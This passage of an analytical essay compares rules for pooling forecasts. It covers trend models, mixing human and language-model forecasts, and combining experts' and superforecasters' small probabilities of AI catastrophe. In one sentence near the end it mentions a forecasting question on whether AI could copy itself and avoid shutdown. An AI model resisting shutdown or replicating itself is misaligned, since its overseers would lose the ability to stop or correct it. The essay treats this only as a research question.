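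Recalibration can't supply missing information. It never changes which of two events has the higher pooled probability, and it adjusts all questions with the same pooled probability identically. The values of a and b can also go out of date when a company replaces the underlying model, since the new one may make different errors.

### Adding a trend model that experts have seen

AI experts have often seen a trend model's output before giving their own forecasts. When they have, the pool already contains the model, which weakens the case for adding it separately. Otherwise, adding it seems natural, especially since the XPT's individual forecasters failed to beat simple trend extrapolation.

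For example, the AI Futures Project's model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Brendan Halstead lowered this to 60% to account for possible errors in the model. Averaging the two figures would give 65%, undoing half of his correction. If we trust his judgment about the model, we should use his 60%.

With a linear pool, we can calculate how much influence the trend model really has. If the experts' own forecasts already give it a weight of s, and we add it to the pool with a weight of w, its total weight is

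w + (1 − w)s.

Suppose an expert would have said 80%, but sees a trend model's forecast of 60% and moves halfway, to 70%. If we then average the expert's 70% with the model's 60%, we get 65%. The model now has three quarters of the weight, although the average appears to give it half.

Another way to handle this is to apply the extremizing formula to the log pool of the experts' forecasts, with the trend model as the baseline. The factor d then sets how far the experts' additional knowledge moves us from the model. Suppose the model gives 60% and two experts who have seen it give 70% and 75%. The right value of d depends on what lies behind the experts' departures from the model:

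| What the experts' departures reflect | d | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 60% |
| Useful information mixed with error | 0.5 | 67% |
| The same sound additional evidence | 1 | 73% |
| Independent additional evidence | 2 | 82% |

The 82% comes from the prior-corrected multiplicative pool, with the trend model as the prior. Multiplying all three forecasts' odds as though they were independent would give 91%, because it would count the trend three times.

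Nobody seems to have tested these choices on AI trend models, but ForecastBench offers a similar case, because its forecasters see a recent market price for each market question, much as AI experts see a published trend. *The Copier Line*, a forum post by Dominus (2026), analysed the results for 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none were demonstrably more accurate, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Most forecasters would have done better by repeating the price than by adjusting it, which suggests a value of d below one for them.

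An AI trend model probably deserves less deference than a market price. A price combines many people's views and changes with news, whereas a trend model uses only the data series its makers chose and may leave out a planned slowdown or a shortage of chips. The best test would be to ask experts for forecasts before and after they see the model, then check which were closer to the outcome.

### Mixing human and machine forecasts

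If people and language models are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. With equal error variances and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the average has 20% less error variance than either alone. With a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only 5%.

There is some evidence that people and models have different strengths. In Metaculus's spring contest, the bot team did worse than the professionals on yes/no questions (a score of −2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but better on numeric questions (3.47). The samples were small, and Metaculus warns against relying on these differences. The difference between people and models may be shrinking. Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber (2026), cited by Peng and colleagues, found that more accurate language models make forecasts that correlate more closely with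 those of human crowds.

A language model's forecasts can correlate with market prices because the model copies them. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Averaging such forecasts with the market prices would leave the prices almost unchanged.

ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. Dominus compares them on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but the price alone would have scored 70.9. Showing a model what people think can therefore make its forecast much better without making it a useful addition to theirs. To find out whether a model has something to add, we need the forecast it makes before seeing the human one.

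Letting models influence people's forecasts can cause a similar problem. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered experiment with 991 participants in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%, even when its instructions made it overconfident. But if everyone on a panel consults the same assistant, their errors may become more alike. Suppose 20 people each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Their average has a typical error of 4.9 points. If an assistant lowers each person's error to 8.5 points but raises the correlation to 0.5, the typical error of the average rises to 6.2 points.

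Giving forecasters different material may help to prevent this. The same survey reports that language models revise their forecasts more substantively and follow one another less when each receives its own share of the evidence. Discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. A mixed panel could apply both findings by using several unrelated models and collecting everyone's first forecasts separately before letting people and models see each other's reasoning.

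### How far ahead the tests look

None of these tests covers long-run questions about AI. Peng and colleagues used forecasts made from July 2024 onward on questions that resolved by September 2026, so no forecast looked more than 26 months ahead. They had enough data to analyse politics and finance separately, but did not test AI questions as a category. Metaculus's spring contest included AI questions, but all its questions resolved within months. One asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. Answering that requires following the news, which is a different skill from judging how AI will develop over decades.

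Weights learned on such questions may not carry over to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A language model can find recent evidence that bears directly on a question about next month, but much of what it can find about 2050 is other people's forecasts. The 241 models in Kauk's survey may have been repeating those forecasts when they gave such similar answers about AI risk. A panel that pools long-run forecasts should therefore not give each language model the same weight as a person. It would be safer to combine several different models into one forecast, count it as a single panelist, and raise its weight only if the models prove to improve the panel's forecasts on AI questions that resolve over several years.

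## Pooling small probabilities of catastrophe

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for a study called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were "concerned" domain experts, suggested by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism community. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

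Over eight weeks of reading and debate, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. If we treat the two final medians as two reports, the pooling rules give the following results:

| Rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Linear pool (and the median of the two reports) | 10.1% |
| Log pool | 1.7% |
| Log pool, extremized away from 50% by a factor of √3 | 0.09% |
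| Multiplicative pool | 0.03% |

The highest result is more than 300 times the lowest. The two lowest are below even the skeptics' forecast, because both rules assume that everyone started at 50% and therefore treat even a forecast of 20% as evidence against a catastrophe. The corrected multiplicative pool is 2.9% with a shared prior of 1%, but a prior of 0.1% raises it to 23%, which is higher than either group's forecast. Nobody knows the right prior for an event that has never happened. The participants had also spent weeks sharing their evidence, so multiplying their odds would count much of it twice, which leaves the linear pool, the log pool and the median as the remaining options.

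### What each rule does with an extreme report

The participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. According to the institute, many skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. If one of these outlooks is right and we trust them equally, the probability of catastrophe is the average, 10.1%, and we should use that figure to calculate expected harm. We should then buy a safeguard that is worth buying at any risk above 5%, but someone using the log pool would decline it.

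The linear pool's weakness is that the highest report largely determines it. Even if we gave the concerned group just 5% of the weight, the pool would be 1.1%, nine times the skeptics' figure. In a larger panel, if 99 people say 0.01% and one says 50%, the linear pool is 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from one person. The result therefore depends mainly on how likely we think the most worried people are to be right.

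The log pool responds to both groups' forecasts, and would fall from 1.7% to 0.17% if the skeptics cut theirs a hundredfold. It is externally Bayesian, which suits participants who spent weeks sharing evidence, but this property doesn't make its pooled prior correct.

The same sensitivity lets a single report near zero dominate the log pool, and such answers can be very unstable. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT announcement noticed that members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% in one version of a question and one in 15 million in a version that asked for odds. Pooling each answer with an expert's 20% gives:

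| Public's answer | Linear pool | Log pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| One in 15 million | 10.0% | 0.013% |

An employee of the institute replied that the format probably affected the XPT's own participants less, since most experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds had lowered the skeptics' forecast from 0.12% to 0.012%, the log pool would have dropped from 1.7% to 0.5%.

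A forecaster who gives a very small probability may also have left out the chance that their reasoning is wrong. Suppose their argument implies a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk is 5% if it is. Their overall probability should then be about 0.05%, which is about 500 times the risk their argument implies. Anyone who plans to use the log pool should ask forecasters for this overall probability.

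A few extreme forecasts at either end barely move the median, but when a group splits into two camps, the median depends mainly on which camp has more members. The institute chose to recruit eleven people from each camp, so the median of all 22 forecasts would reflect that choice more than the participants' beliefs.

### Other estimates of catastrophe

The rules' results differ less when the forecasts are closer together. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The table compares these forecasts with the XPT's figures for all causes and with the forecasts on two questions from the 22-person study.

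| Event | Lower median | Higher median | Linear pool | Log pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (22-person study) | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 (XPT) | 0.38% | 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 (XPT) | 1% | 6% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 (XPT) | 9% | 20% | 14.5% | 13.6% | 2.4% |
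| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years (22-person study) | 30% | 40% | 35% | 35% | 22% |

The skeptics and the concerned group nearly agree on the question about the next 1,000 years, which covers not only extinction but also outcomes such as a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being. The choice between the linear and log pools therefore makes little difference on that question. Much of the two groups' disagreement is about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Their long-run agreement is of little help to a government deciding what to do this decade, because it would have far more time to respond if the skeptics are right.

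LEAP's panelists gave more recent forecasts in May and June 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance of this at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the chances rise to 1% and 10%. Under rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100 at 15%.

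Combining forecasts for different scenarios requires a linear pool, because only one of the scenarios will happen. If progress could only be slow or rapid, and rapid progress had a 30% chance, forecasts of 10% risk under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress would imply an overall risk by 2100 of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. The log pool with the same weights would give 3.3%, which is inconsistent with those forecasts.

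### Risk models with several steps

Many estimates of AI risk come from a chain of steps. A forecaster gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. With several forecasters, we have to decide whether to pool before or after multiplying.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps. One forecaster gives each step a 90% probability, for an overall probability of 72.9%, and another gives each step 10%, for an overall probability of 0.1%.

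| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply each forecaster's steps, then average the totals | 36.5% |
| Average the forecasts for each step, then multiply | 12.5% |
| Multiply each forecaster's steps, then take the log pool of the totals | 4.9% |

Taking the log pool at each step and then multiplying also gives 12.5%. Because the log pool lacks the marginalization property, it gives two results for the same forecasts, 12.5% and 4.9%.

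If one of the forecasters has the right model and we trust them equally, the answer is 36.5%. Averaging step by step assumes that someone who proves right about one step is no more likely to be right about the next. With two steps, the size of the error is easy to see:

average of the totals = product of the averages + covariance of the forecasters' answers to the two steps.

The covariance is positive if people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the other. That seems likely for AI risk. In the XPT, people who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.

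The order of averaging and multiplying matters little if people disagree about only one step. In the 22-person study, the concerned group gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the skeptics gave 90%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the concerned group's forecasts imply a 22.7% chance of catastrophe once it arrives, and the skeptics' forecasts imply 0.13%. Averaging each step and then multiplying gives 89% × 11.4% = 10.2%, almost the same as averaging the totals. This is approximate because the medians may come from different people, but it suggests that nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

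Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) shows how large the effect can be. Bates asked 42 readers of websites that discuss AI risk to give probabilities for six steps that lead from the invention of AGI to an AI permanently disempowering humanity. The steps were adapted from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The log pool of the results was 1.6%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

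Readers asked what would happen with other methods. Bates's replies make it possible to separate the effect of mixing people's answers from the effect of the pooling rule:

| | Linear pool | Log pool |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mixing answers from different people | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Mixing answers from different people nearly halves the linear pool's estimate, because it breaks up the sets of answers from people who were worried about every step. Switching from the linear pool to the log pool has a much larger effect, cutting the estimate from 17.3% to 2.3% even when each person's answers stay together.

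Bates contrasted the 1.6% with an estimate of 18.7% that ignored uncertainty about each step. That estimate also used the log pool, but applied it to each step before multiplying. Multiplying the ordinary averages for the six steps gives 9.7%, which matches the average of the simulations, as expected when the answers are drawn independently. So the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from applying the log pool to the totals instead of the steps, as in the example with three steps.

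The 1.6% can't be the overall probability if the simulated results represent possible worlds. In 7.6% of them, the risk was above 35%, and these alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall probability. The 1.6% was also sensitive to a few answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the log-pooled estimate rose to about 7%.

Bates replied that the distribution mattered more than any summary of it, since a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies. That is a good reason to find out which world we live in, but a survey of opinions does not show how likely each one is. For example, everyone would answer 50% if they thought the outcome was a toss-up, but they might also all answer 50% if they thought we were either almost safe or almost doomed and couldn't tell which.

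The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the number of alien civilizations. The average number can mislead, because an average of five billion civilizations is compatible with a 50% chance that there are none. Averaging probabilities of a single catastrophe doesn't have this problem. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss is 18%, the average of the two.

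Pooling step by step can also make the risk look too high. Suppose one model gives a constant 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and an equally credible one gives 0.02%. Over 75 years, these compound to 78% and 1.5%, which average to 40%. If we instead pool year by year, averaging the annual risks to 1.01% and then compounding, we get 53%. This is too high because each safe year is evidence for the less dangerous model, so the pooled annual risk should fall over time rather than stay at 1.01%.

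Even a single forecaster can go wrong by treating steps as independent, and no pooling rule can correct this error if every forecaster makes it. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and an AI catastrophe, and argues that the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first seems. For instance, if each of four layers has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6% if they fail independently, but 50% if they always fail together.

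### Scoring without outcomes

We would learn little about which rule was best by waiting until 2100. Suppose we trust the skeptics and the concerned group equally, and no catastrophe happens by then. The skeptics gave this outcome 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%, so we should raise the skeptics' weight only from 50% to 56%. Forecasts of extinction are also a problem because people can score them only if extinction hasn't happened, so the rule that gives the lowest probability will always score best.

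One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median of another skilled team. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to earn the most by giving their honest best guess about the event, which requires rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. The method works if each team expects the other to reason well. But a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% and thinks the other team's median will be 0.4% can expect to earn more by answering 0.4%.

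The XPT used a version of this method for its long-range questions. People who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The median superforecaster estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.38%, but it was 0.088% among the 20% of superforecasters who best predicted others' views. Replacing 0.38% with 0.088% when pooling with the experts' 3% lowers the log pool from 1.1% to 0.5%, but lowers the linear pool only from 1.7% to 1.5%.

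These scores are weak grounds for preferring the lower figures. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may know one another's opinions. Reciprocal scoring also can't show which pooling rule is most accurate, because it rewards agreement with a median, which is itself the result of one pooling rule.

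Another approach is to find short-run questions that bear on the long-run risk. The 22-person study looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organization, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow a typical gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Accuracy on the XPT's ordinary short-run questions has also been little help.

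Questions about other rare events can test whether people's small probabilities are well calibrated. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is only 5%. If the true probabilities are 0.1%, the chance that none happens is 74%. A few hundred questions could reveal a tenfold exaggeration. But someone who is calibrated about floods and bank failures may still be wrong about AI. Karger and colleagues also suggest letting forecasters practise on simulated worlds, where they can see how often events with probabilities below 1% occur.

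Some mistakes in forecasts can be found before the outcomes are known. One XPT participant recalled others giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Survey organizers can ask people to fix such answers before pooling. They can also ask for each small probability both as a percentage and as odds, and send back any answers that don't match. These checks would help the log pool most, because it is the most sensitive to careless answers near zero.

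### Reporting the spread

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects using these numbers in government. The essay argues that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Its example is limiting the open release of AI models, which would harm the people and companies that benefit from open release. It accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

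This is a strong objection to presenting 10.1% or 1.7% as a measured risk. But a government that ignores the forecasts still has to decide whether to act, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small enough. The government can instead report each group's forecast and ask which decisions depend on the difference. Suppose a safeguard would prevent the catastrophe entirely. Both the skeptics and the concerned group should want it if it costs less than 0.12% of the loss, and neither should if it costs more than 20%, so the pooling rule affects the decision only when the cost is between those limits.

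People with very different forecasts may also want similar policies. Several skeptics in the 22-person study considered a 1% risk high, and one thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

A report should give the two groups' medians separately, along with the number of people in each and the exact definition of the event. A range of "0.12% to 20%" is less informative, because readers may assume that most forecasts lie near the middle. If the report also includes a pooled number, it should state the pooling rule and the weights.

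The spread also shows how much it would be worth paying to resolve the disagreement. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100. If everyone put the risk at 10%, the safeguard would be worth buying, with no disagreement to resolve. If half say 20% and half say 0.12%, the linear pool is still about 10%, so the safeguard is still worth buying. But if we could first find out which group was right, we would buy it only if the 20% group was, and the expected cost would fall from 5 units to (5 + 0.12)/2 ≈ 2.6. A study that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 2.4 units. A study that narrowed the gap only as much as the METR question would be worth nothing here unless it could change the decision to buy.
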